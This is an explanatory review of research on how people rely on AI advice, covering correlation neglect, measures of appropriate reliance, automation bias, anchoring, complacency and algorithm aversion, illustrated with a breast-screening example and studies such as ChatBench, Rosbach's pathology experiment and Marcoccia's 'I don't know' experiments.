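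A clinician's errors may also overlap more with the tool's once she has seen its advice. Shi and colleagues gave some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The human groups were about as accurate with these answers (61.7 per cent) as without them (62.5 per cent). But on the questions that Sonnet had got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy was 20.6 per cent with the answers and 36.7 per cent without. The researchers caution that they compared conditions and didn't establish a causal effect. Still, a clinician who wants to use the tool's agreement as a check should probably form her own view before seeing its advice.

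### Counting the same evidence twice

*Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration. In *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an article from MIT's news office, Zewe (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as verification of her wrong diagnosis.

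*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each have some pieces of evidence, or *cues*, about a yes-or-no question. Whichever has more cues is right more often. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person turns her own evidence into one number and the AI's into another, positive for yes and negative for no. She then multiplies the AI's number by a weight and adds it to her own. Kong and colleagues call this weight trust, but it is closer to reliance because it describes what she does with the advice. A weight of 1 means she doesn't discount the AI's evidence.

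Suppose the clinician has 20 cues about a scan and is right 80 per cent of the time. The tool has ten cues, nine of which she also has, and is right 72 per cent of the time. If she recognizes the overlap, she adds only the one new cue and is right about 81 per cent of the time. If she neglects the overlap and gives the tool's evidence a weight of 1, she counts nine cues twice. By the formula in the model, she is then right about 79 per cent of the time, slightly less than without the tool, but expects to be right 85 per cent of the time. The loss of accuracy is small, but her overconfidence is large enough to matter whenever she compares a probability with a threshold.

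With 90 per cent overlap and a weight of 1, this clinician gains from a tool only if it is right between about 77 and 81 per cent of the time. A weaker tool makes her less accurate, while a stronger one would do better without her because she dilutes its answers. With 30 per cent overlap, any tool with an accuracy of up to about 90 per cent helps her. Kong and colleagues conclude that developers should train an AI to supply what people miss, even if this doesn't make it more accurate overall.

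They also find that giving the AI too little weight can protect a person who neglects overlap. If the clinician halves the weight, a tool stops harming her once it is right about 74 per cent of the time, rather than 77, but she also makes less use of a good tool. The team can do worse than the better of the clinician and the AI, but not worse than both. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim in the MIT article, which WebWire reprinted, that with strong neglect and a lot of overlap the team will do worse than either would alone.

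Kong and colleagues compared how people weigh an AI's advice with how an ideal reasoner would, using data from ChatBench. In that experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models from 2024. They were right 61.2 per cent of the time alone and 82.4 per cent with help, but gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have given it. People using the stronger model, GPT-4o, were right 85.1 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4 per cent of the time. People using the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, did about as well as that model alone.

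The researchers could rule out that people ignored overlap completely, but they couldn't determine how much of it people noticed. They estimated the overlap at only 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama, and at about 20 per cent in mathematics, where it was highest. Given the weight people gave the AI, the theoretical model predicts that ignoring overlap completely does harm only when overlap exceeds about 86 per cent. The experiment came nowhere near that level, and it found that people relied on the AI too little.

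Raising everyone's trust in the AI would not have reliably improved their decisions. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's whenever they differed, using the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for people, and did 2.6 points better than they did. With Llama, it did 1.4 points worse than people. The researchers attribute this to people's ability to read and judge the AI's reasoning, which the rule could not do.

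Radiologists may be at greater risk of double-counting than these workers were, because a radiologist and the tool examine the same image. Kong and colleagues suggest applying their method to radiology. Such a study would need the radiologist's verdict with and without the tool, the tool's own verdict and the true diagnosis.

### Decisions without a right answer to check

The calculations so far assume that the clinician knows her options and what she wants, and can find out later who was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers now apply trust calibration to many decisions that don't meet these conditions.

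In one hypothetical case, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, and the hiker takes it. The path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual standard, the hiker did well to trust the tool and follow its advice, because the tool was trustworthy and the advice was correct. But the tool had compared only the lengths of the two paths, and the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

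Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the possible states and consequences are known, and more information can fill in any missing probabilities. In a *large-world* problem, some of the states, options or goals are themselves unknown. They argue that calibrating trust requires a small world because three conditions must hold. Somebody must be able to tell whether the advice was correct. The standard of correctness must stay the same, but an AI may change what its user wants. The options and goals must also be fixed in advance, so that the person only has to decide whether to trust the advice. In their view, following advice is one of several ways to handle uncertainty, along with adopting a rule or proceeding in small steps, and a person has to choose among these before the quality of the advice matters.

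In a medical case, a program might recommend surgery to a woman of 84 with a weak heart and a small, slow-growing tumour. She could instead take tablets, or leave the tumour alone and have regular scans. She may not know how much an extra year is worth to her compared with a spring spent in hospital, and talking to the program may change her mind about that. Five years later, her doctors will know whether she survived, but they won't be able to say whether the recommendation was right.

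One reply is that such problems only need a better formal description, and Benk and Sokol discuss two versions of it. Guo and colleagues (2024) define reliance with statistical decision theory, which assumes the value of each outcome is known and compares people with an ideal reasoner. Hullman and colleagues (2025) show that experiments on AI advice often leave the decision problem underspecified, and argue that these underspecified experiments can describe what people do but can't show that they decided badly. Benk and Sokol answer that the first approach works only once someone has settled what the problem is, and that the second excludes the decisions they care most about.

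The formal approach can handle more vagueness than this answer allows. The screening clinic only has to decide whether a missed cancer is more or less than 12.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and people who disagree about the exact ratio may well agree about that. The hiker's problem also looks less like a large world once someone adds shelter and the risk of injury to the comparison. The tool answered its question well, but the question was badly chosen, and a better specification would have exposed the danger. Still, a formal model can't supply an option that nobody has thought of, and it has no fixed values to work with when a woman is still finding out what she wants.

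Calibration therefore suits recalls, sepsis alerts and fake reviews, where the same few options recur and someone can usually establish the truth afterwards. Benk and Sokol accept that it is useful for well-defined decisions. Their objection applies to only part of a choice like the 84-year-old's. If the program predicts that 80 in 100 such patients will be alive in five years, a hospital can check that forecast against its records. Her doctor can then have calibrated trust in the forecast while treating the recommendation as one opinion about her life.

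In the remaining cases, Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out their goals, options and strategies, and to judge a decision more by how it was made than by how it turned out. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. This kind of help would also still require trust, because a patient who asks a program to list her options depends on it not to leave one out, and her doctor has no complete list to check it against.

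## How appropriate reliance is measured

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a machine, count how often they follow it, or check whether they followed it when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Only the last method measures appropriate reliance. It requires that someone can later establish the right answer, and it is the hardest of the three to carry out in a working clinic.

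### Questionnaires and agreement rates

A trust questionnaire can measure how dependable a clinician finds a tool, but this is only a rough guide to what she does with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares people's questionnaire scores for reliance on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People tended to report less reliance if they used the underlying evidence in their decisions, and more if they used the AI's explanations. A hospital that surveyed its staff might therefore mistake careful checking of the evidence for distrust of the tool.

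Researchers can also measure behaviour. The *agreement rate* is the share of final answers that match the machine's. The *switching rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the machine's answer. A hospital can calculate both from its records without knowing who had cancer. The German radiologists had a switching rate of 48 per cent on the alerts they saw, but that figure does not show whether they should have accepted more alerts or fewer.

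Another weakness of agreement as a measure is that two competent judges agree on most cases anyway. Even so, Benk and Sokol point out that researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

### Answering twice

To find out what the advice changed, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without it. They usually run a two-step test, in which people answer, see the advice and answer again. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Four studies, including some that also used the two-step test, showed the advice along with the task. In that design, a person who agrees with the advice may have followed it or may have reached the same answer independently.

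The two-step test also changes the behavior it measures. When the AI answers first, a busy clinician may glance at its flag and never form her own view. In the test she has to form one before she sees the flag, which takes time and gives her an answer to defend. She may follow the tool less than she would in ordinary work. The results apply most directly to arrangements like the German alerts, where the radiologist also answers first.

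### Two rates and a hundred cases

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures based on the two-step test. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

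relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose the clinician gives yes-or-no answers on 100 scans, sees the tool's answers and then answers again. She keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with her.

| First answers | Cases | What the clinician does | Right at the end | Agrees with the tool at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
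| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 | 60 |
| Only the tool right | 20 | Switches in 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Only the clinician right | 12 | Holds firm in 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 | 88 |

Her relative AI reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent. She agrees with the tool in 88 of the 100 cases, but in 68 of those she already agreed with it before she saw its answer. Her accuracy rises from 72 to 80 per cent, which only equals the tool's own accuracy, because she kept her correct answer in six cases that the tool got wrong but rejected its correct advice in six others.

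The two rates need to be read together. A clinician who always switches scores 100 and 0 per cent, and one who never switches scores 0 and 100. The rates of a clinician who switches at random also add up to about 100, however often she switches. The rates of the clinician in this example add up to 120, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad. If she had switched at random in 20 of the 32 disagreements, her accuracy would have been about 77 per cent.

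An intervention can raise one rate and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case, but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. Examples may have made people more willing to switch. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a similar problem with a single overall score. Explanations raised that score by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent). The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

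Before Schemmer and colleagues, most researchers compared only the advice and the final answer, which Raees and Papangelis call the *traditional view*. On this view, the clinician over-relies whenever she ends up with the tool's wrong answer, as she does in 14 of the 20 cases where the tool is wrong, or 70 per cent. But in eight of those 14 cases, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those eight, so she switches to the tool's wrong answer in six of the remaining 12 cases, or 50 per cent. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same six cases by all 32 disagreements, which gives 19 per cent. Rates of over-reliance from different studies may therefore not be comparable, because researchers divide by different sets of cases.

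However, Schemmer's two rates leave out the cases where the clinician and the tool are both wrong. The tool's agreement may make the clinician more confident in a mistake, especially if she overlooks that she and the tool relied on some of the same evidence, and neither rate would measure this effect.

### How far advice moves people

Some answers are numbers rather than a yes or no. For these, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

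weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight given to advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the initial gap between that estimate and the advice. If a clinician puts the chance of cancer at 20 per cent, the tool says 60 and she moves to 30, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. The weight is undefined when the two initial estimates are equal and unstable when they are close. It also doesn't depend on whether the clinician or the tool was right. In yes-or-no cases, the average weight over all disagreements equals the switching rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the tool's answer.

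In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) focus more on whether a machine's influence does good or harm. In their *dominance view*, researchers sort cases by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong, and label each of the eight combinations beneficial or detrimental. The tool in the example turned 14 wrong answers into right ones and six right answers into wrong ones. Researchers can also express the overall effect as an odds ratio. The clinician's odds of being right were 72 to 28 before the advice and 80 to 20 after it, which gives a ratio of about 1.6.

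This view's labels can be confusing. In Raees and Papangelis's summary, the 14 useful switches count as "beneficial over-reliance", because "over-reliance" there means deferring to the machine, whether or not it is right. Unlike Schemmer's rates, this view includes the cases where both the person and the machine were wrong.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) developed further measures of influence in *Under what influence*. They found that AI influenced decisions most when people read X-rays. With MRI scans, people held on to their first answers so strongly that it undermined the AI's potential benefit. Agreement scores had not shown such differences.

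### The right rate on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction. In many experiments, people with an AI's advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. But researchers who examine the errors often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much.

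Guo and colleagues distinguish how often a person follows the machine from the cases in which she follows it. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that she chooses the machine's answer when it differs from her own first answer. For the clinician, this is 20 out of 32, or 62.5 per cent. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and must choose between the same two answers.

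Suppose 20 of the 32 disagreements concern ordinary breasts, where the tool is right in 16 cases, and 12 concern dense breasts, where it is right in four. Suppose also that nothing else on the scans helps to show who is right. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on ordinary breasts and the clinician's first answer on dense ones. This resolves 24 disagreements correctly and brings the total to 84 right answers. Guo and colleagues call this score the *rational benchmark*. The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the better of the two sources, here the tool's 80. Combining the two judgements can therefore add at most four right answers.

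The ideal decision-maker follows the tool in 20 of the 32 disagreements, exactly as often as the real clinician does. She relies on it at the right rate but on the wrong cases. A colleague who gave the same first answers but always switched would also score 80, for a different reason. Guo and colleagues measure the difference with two quantities:

reliance loss = (R − R<sub>m</sub>) ÷ (R − R<sub>0</sub>)

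discrimination loss = (R<sub>m</sub> − B) ÷ (R − R<sub>0</sub>)

R is the benchmark (84), R<sub>0</sub> the baseline (80) and B the person's actual score (80). R<sub>m</sub> is the best score an ideal decision-maker could get while following the machine exactly as often as this person did. For the clinician, R<sub>m</sub> is 84, so her reliance loss is 0 and her discrimination loss is 1. For the colleague, R<sub>m</sub> is 80, so the reliance loss is 1 and the discrimination loss is 0. Telling the clinician to trust the tool more, or less, would not address her problem, because she needs to learn that it does badly on dense breasts.

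Guo and colleagues applied this method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions from an American law-school admission test with an AI's help. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve results further, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo's team found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

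Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2019) ran another experiment, on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether a person and an AI together can beat the AI alone.

The remaining experiment concerns the two-step test itself. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and others saw it straight away. Fogliato's team found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The two-step test may therefore make the rate at which people follow advice look more appropriate than it is in ordinary use.

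The benchmark is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed cases as the only possible ones, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know who was right each time. In the screening example, that would raise the benchmark from 84 to 92 and make the clinician's judgement look much worse than it is. They report that a more cautious method that groups similar cases supported the same conclusions. Their framework doesn't yet cover numerical estimates, where people often settle between their own figure and the machine's.

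### What participants knew, and who they were

A person can be blamed for a bad decision only if she had the information to make a good one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that participants often lack that information. This is the early version of the 2025 paper that Benk and Sokol criticize.

In a hypothetical experiment, people decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the model is right 80 per cent of the time and show its confidence in each prediction, but don't say how many flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence score means. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the chance of a delay from this information. So if participants follow more wrong advice when they also see explanations, the researchers can report that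 difference, but they can't call it a flaw in people's reasoning.

The same thing could easily happen with scans. In the screening clinic, a flagged scan has a 7.5 per cent chance of showing cancer. If a researcher assembles a test set in which half the scans show cancer, a scan flagged by the same tool has about an 89 per cent chance. A clinician who doesn't know about the change may sensibly dismiss many of the flags, and the researcher would record this as under-reliance.

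Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their criteria applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best answer in at least one condition. In 25, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants, so someone trying to earn the most money might have looked like a poor decision-maker. Even a well-specified experiment is limited, because clinicians at work have goals and beliefs that no researcher gave them.

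Raees and Papangelis's April 2026 review covers more recent work. They started with 729 search results and selected 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Ten used the traditional view, ten used Schemmer's rates and two used the dominance view. Thirteen measured over-reliance as such but only eight measured under-reliance, so the literature may contain more evidence about people who trust machines too much than about people who ignore them.

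Novices, usually crowd workers recruited online, took part in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI. A crowd worker who labels a hotel review as fake has little to lose from a mistake and no professional skill to weigh against the machine's. The rates in these studies may therefore be a poor guide to how radiologists behave. The review found mixed results for interventions, with seven positive, five negative and six showing no clear effect. This count combines methods as different as second opinions and displays of uncertainty, so it can't show whether any particular method works.

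Clinicians may also value a tool for reasons none of these measures capture. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) makes this criticism of research on clinical decision support, where researchers often judge a system by trust, reliance, acceptance or performance on the task the AI was trained for. If a tool lets a clinician finish her scans sooner with the same accuracy, her reliance rates won't show that benefit.

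### Does the pair beat its better member?

Complementary performance means that the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. The clinician in the example doesn't achieve it, because although the tool raises her accuracy by eight points, the two together are no more accurate than the tool alone. Many reports of successful AI assistance compare the pair only with people working alone. The German screening study, for example, compared readers who used the tool with readers who didn't, so it doesn't show how much the readers added to the tool's performance.

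The best-known synthesis of such experiments is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published in 2024. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision tasks, and results were more favourable in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Pairs tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better.

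That pattern fits the explanation suggested for the fake hotel reviews, that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the machine. The average needs careful interpretation, however, because in experiments like Lai and Tan's the AI was much better at the task than the people, so the pair had almost nothing to gain and plenty to lose. A shortfall in those experiments is weak evidence about what would happen when the person and the AI have different strengths.

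Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models. Raees and Papangelis's review includes studies up to 2025 but doesn't pool comparisons between human-machine teams and their better member. Individual results from newer systems still show the same difficulty. In the ChatBench data, for example, people using GPT-4o did slightly worse than the model alone.

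## Why people rely on machines too much or too little

A clinician can call a healthy woman back for more tests because a software tool flagged her scan and, an hour later, dismiss the tool's flag on a real tumour. These errors have different causes, and some conditions that reduce one make the other more likely.

The term *automation bias* describes, but doesn't explain, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, even when that evidence is correct. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as when the clinician recalls a woman because the machine flagged a fold of tissue that the clinician would normally recognize as harmless. In an error of omission, a person fails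 to act because the machine didn't prompt her, as when the clinician passes an unflagged scan with a tumour she would have seen on her own.

### Saving effort

Accepting advice takes almost no work compared with checking it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do when they can skip the checking. They gave 1,372 participants questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

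Shaw and Nave let some participants consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Participants consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without the chatbot when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Some of them must therefore have accepted a wrong answer to a question they could have solved alone. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, and distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, which is deliberately handing a limited task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability.

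Accepting answers unchecked is sometimes reasonable. If the 25-point gain and 15-point loss stayed the same, a chatbot would raise average accuracy on these questions as long as it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Saving effort does harm when an easy check would have caught a serious mistake. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, users defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

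### Anchoring on a number already seen

An *anchor* is a number that pulls later estimates towards it, even when the number is wrong or irrelevant. A person who sees the machine's figure before settling on her own may anchor on it and end up with an estimate too close to the machine's.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for this effect in 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images unaided and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

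The experts' average error fell when they used the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The AI was a working program that detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a weighted average to the results:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × expert's first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

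If the AI's figure was ten points higher, the expert's final figure was about 4.4 points higher. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. These weights don't prove a bias, because averaging two independent, equally good estimates is a sensible way to reduce error. Stronger evidence of bias comes from the images on which the AI was further from the truth than the expert had been. The experts still moved towards its figure, although less far, so they could only partly tell good advice from bad.

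The researchers measured automation bias separately, using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted a case whenever an expert first placed an image on the correct side of the threshold and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The AI's advice moved experts from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29 assessments. Although the AI made the percentage estimates more accurate on average, it caused more mistakes than it corrected about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for the test.

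The 7 per cent figure is low partly because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. By this method, a clinician who gave way to the tool in six of 100 cases would score 6 per cent, even if those six were half of the cases in which only she had been right.

Automation bias was no more frequent under the time pressure of a countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without it. When the bias did occur, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though that difference is uncertain with so few cases. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. It was measured on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to the weight of advice.

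Every expert worked unaided first, and no group judged the images twice without the AI. A pathologist may give a different answer to the same image two weeks later, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without any advice. Practice might also explain part of the overall improvement.

### Falling vigilance when a system is usually right

*Complacency* means checking a system too little because it has been reliable. It grows during a long run of correct results and mainly causes errors of omission. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes in advance. When the device failed near the end, far fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they had worked without the device.

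Bainbridge pointed out that even motivated people can't watch an uneventful display for long. When a machine has a good record, they also have less reason to try. In the example clinic, only two of the 893 unflagged scans show a cancer, so a clinician who reads them all carefully will read about 450 for each cancer she could find. If the hospital bought a tool that missed one cancer in ten instead of two in ten, she would read about 900 for each.

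Sánchez treats a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

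All the readers saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from complacency rather than anchoring or deference. The researchers also chose the error rate and invented the product, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists follow wrong advice from a real tool.

### Fluent wording and the missing "I don't know"

People often judge how much a speaker knows by how smoothly the speaker talks. This is a poor guide with a language model, which can write equally polished sentences whether or not they are true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people can mistake fluency for accuracy or expertise. Some of the trainee family doctors interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) also named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias. Three recalled a case where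 they had risked being strongly influenced. People can also pick up an AI's confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

A machine's fluent answer may also affect whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online. The language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these details wrong, so following its advice couldn't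 count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the questions and those who could ask it declined 3 per cent.

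The remaining three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 3, the researchers added a reminder of this rule to every question. In Study 4, they also showed the AI's answer automatically instead of letting people ask for it.

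| Percentage of questions | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Study 2, payment | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Study 3, no payment | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Study 3, payment | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Study 4, no payment | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Study 4, payment | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

In the part of Study 4 without payment, the AI lowered the share of right answers by 20 points. Some people must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed, because the share would have stayed the same if the AI had misled only those who would otherwise have said "I don't know".

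Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In Study 3, paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. When AI was available, paid participants were right more often than unpaid ones in all three experiments. They also said "I don't know" more often in Studies 3 and 4, though still far less often than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but they found no clear sign of this. The bad advice was still costly. Under the payment rule in Study 4, the average participant with AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about four cents for the average participant without it.

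Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings, collected only in Study 2, also fit a simpler explanation, that AI made people more confident without changing their threshold. Average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when there was no payment, and 37.7 and 73.5 when there was. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone more than 50 per cent sure, so people who felt about 74 per cent sure had reason to answer, even though their confidence was too high. The experiments also didn't compare fluent answers with hesitant ones, and the researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an available answer, or mistook fluency for knowledge.

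The experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, since the researchers selected questions on which it would fail. If an assistant is usually right, it may be better for people to say "I don't know" less often, and nobody has tested whether they would give that answer as rarely with such an assistant. The researchers also gave participants no record of the AI's accuracy. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models often answered these questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one, so people used to such models may have had good reason to expect help. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, participants without that record may have been badly misled without reasoning badly. All the questions were about films, the payments were small, and the researchers didn't record whether people checked the advice elsewhere.

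### Loss of faith after a visible mistake

People rely on machines too little when they show *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) summarizes a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed a human. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports one explanation, that users want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for an algorithm's errors.

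If clinicians dropped the tool after its first miss, the clinic would soon stop using it. The tool catches eight cancers in ten, so if its misses are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that it will miss at least one of the first ten. A clinician could have learned to expect this from an audit. If she stops looking at the flags anyway, she will miss tumours that the tool would have found. She may also never discover her mistake, because she no longer sees how often the tool is right.

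People can be averse to a machine's advice without having seen it make a mistake. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether someone was being deceptive after seeing an AI's judgment. Their ratings differed from those of the more accurate of two AIs by an average of 26 points when it was very confident of deception, 15 when it was very confident of truthfulness, and eight when it was undecided. Larger differences for confident ratings are partly inevitable, because a person who stays near the middle of the scale will be far from any confident rating. But the difference was larger for confident accusations than for confident judgments of truthfulness, so people seem to have resisted accusations in particular.

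### When people prefer the machine

Logg and colleagues described the reverse pattern, *algorithm appreciation*, in 2019. When estimating numbers, people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. Rosbach and colleagues put the average weight of advice in that work at about 0.45, compared with around 0.3 in most research on advice. In the pathology experiment, the average weight was about 0.5, on a slightly different measure.

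Later researchers have tried to work out when each pattern appears. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Raters scored each task on whether people see AI as more capable than humans and whether the task seems to need a personal approach. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and the task seemed impersonal, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise, they preferred a human. For example, they were reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer, even though it can do this as well as humans can, because they wanted someone to consider their own case.

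Two people can disagree about whether the same task is personal. A radiologist may see flagging scans as routine pattern-matching, while the patient thinks her body is unlike anyone else's. The clinic could then have staff who rely on the tool too much and patients who don't want it used at all.

On average, aversion appears to be mild. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 people and found that responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations less favourable. They argue that this resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often comes from how researchers study it. A preference for humans also isn't the same as under-reliance, because someone who prefers a human doctor to a worse machine has made no mistake.

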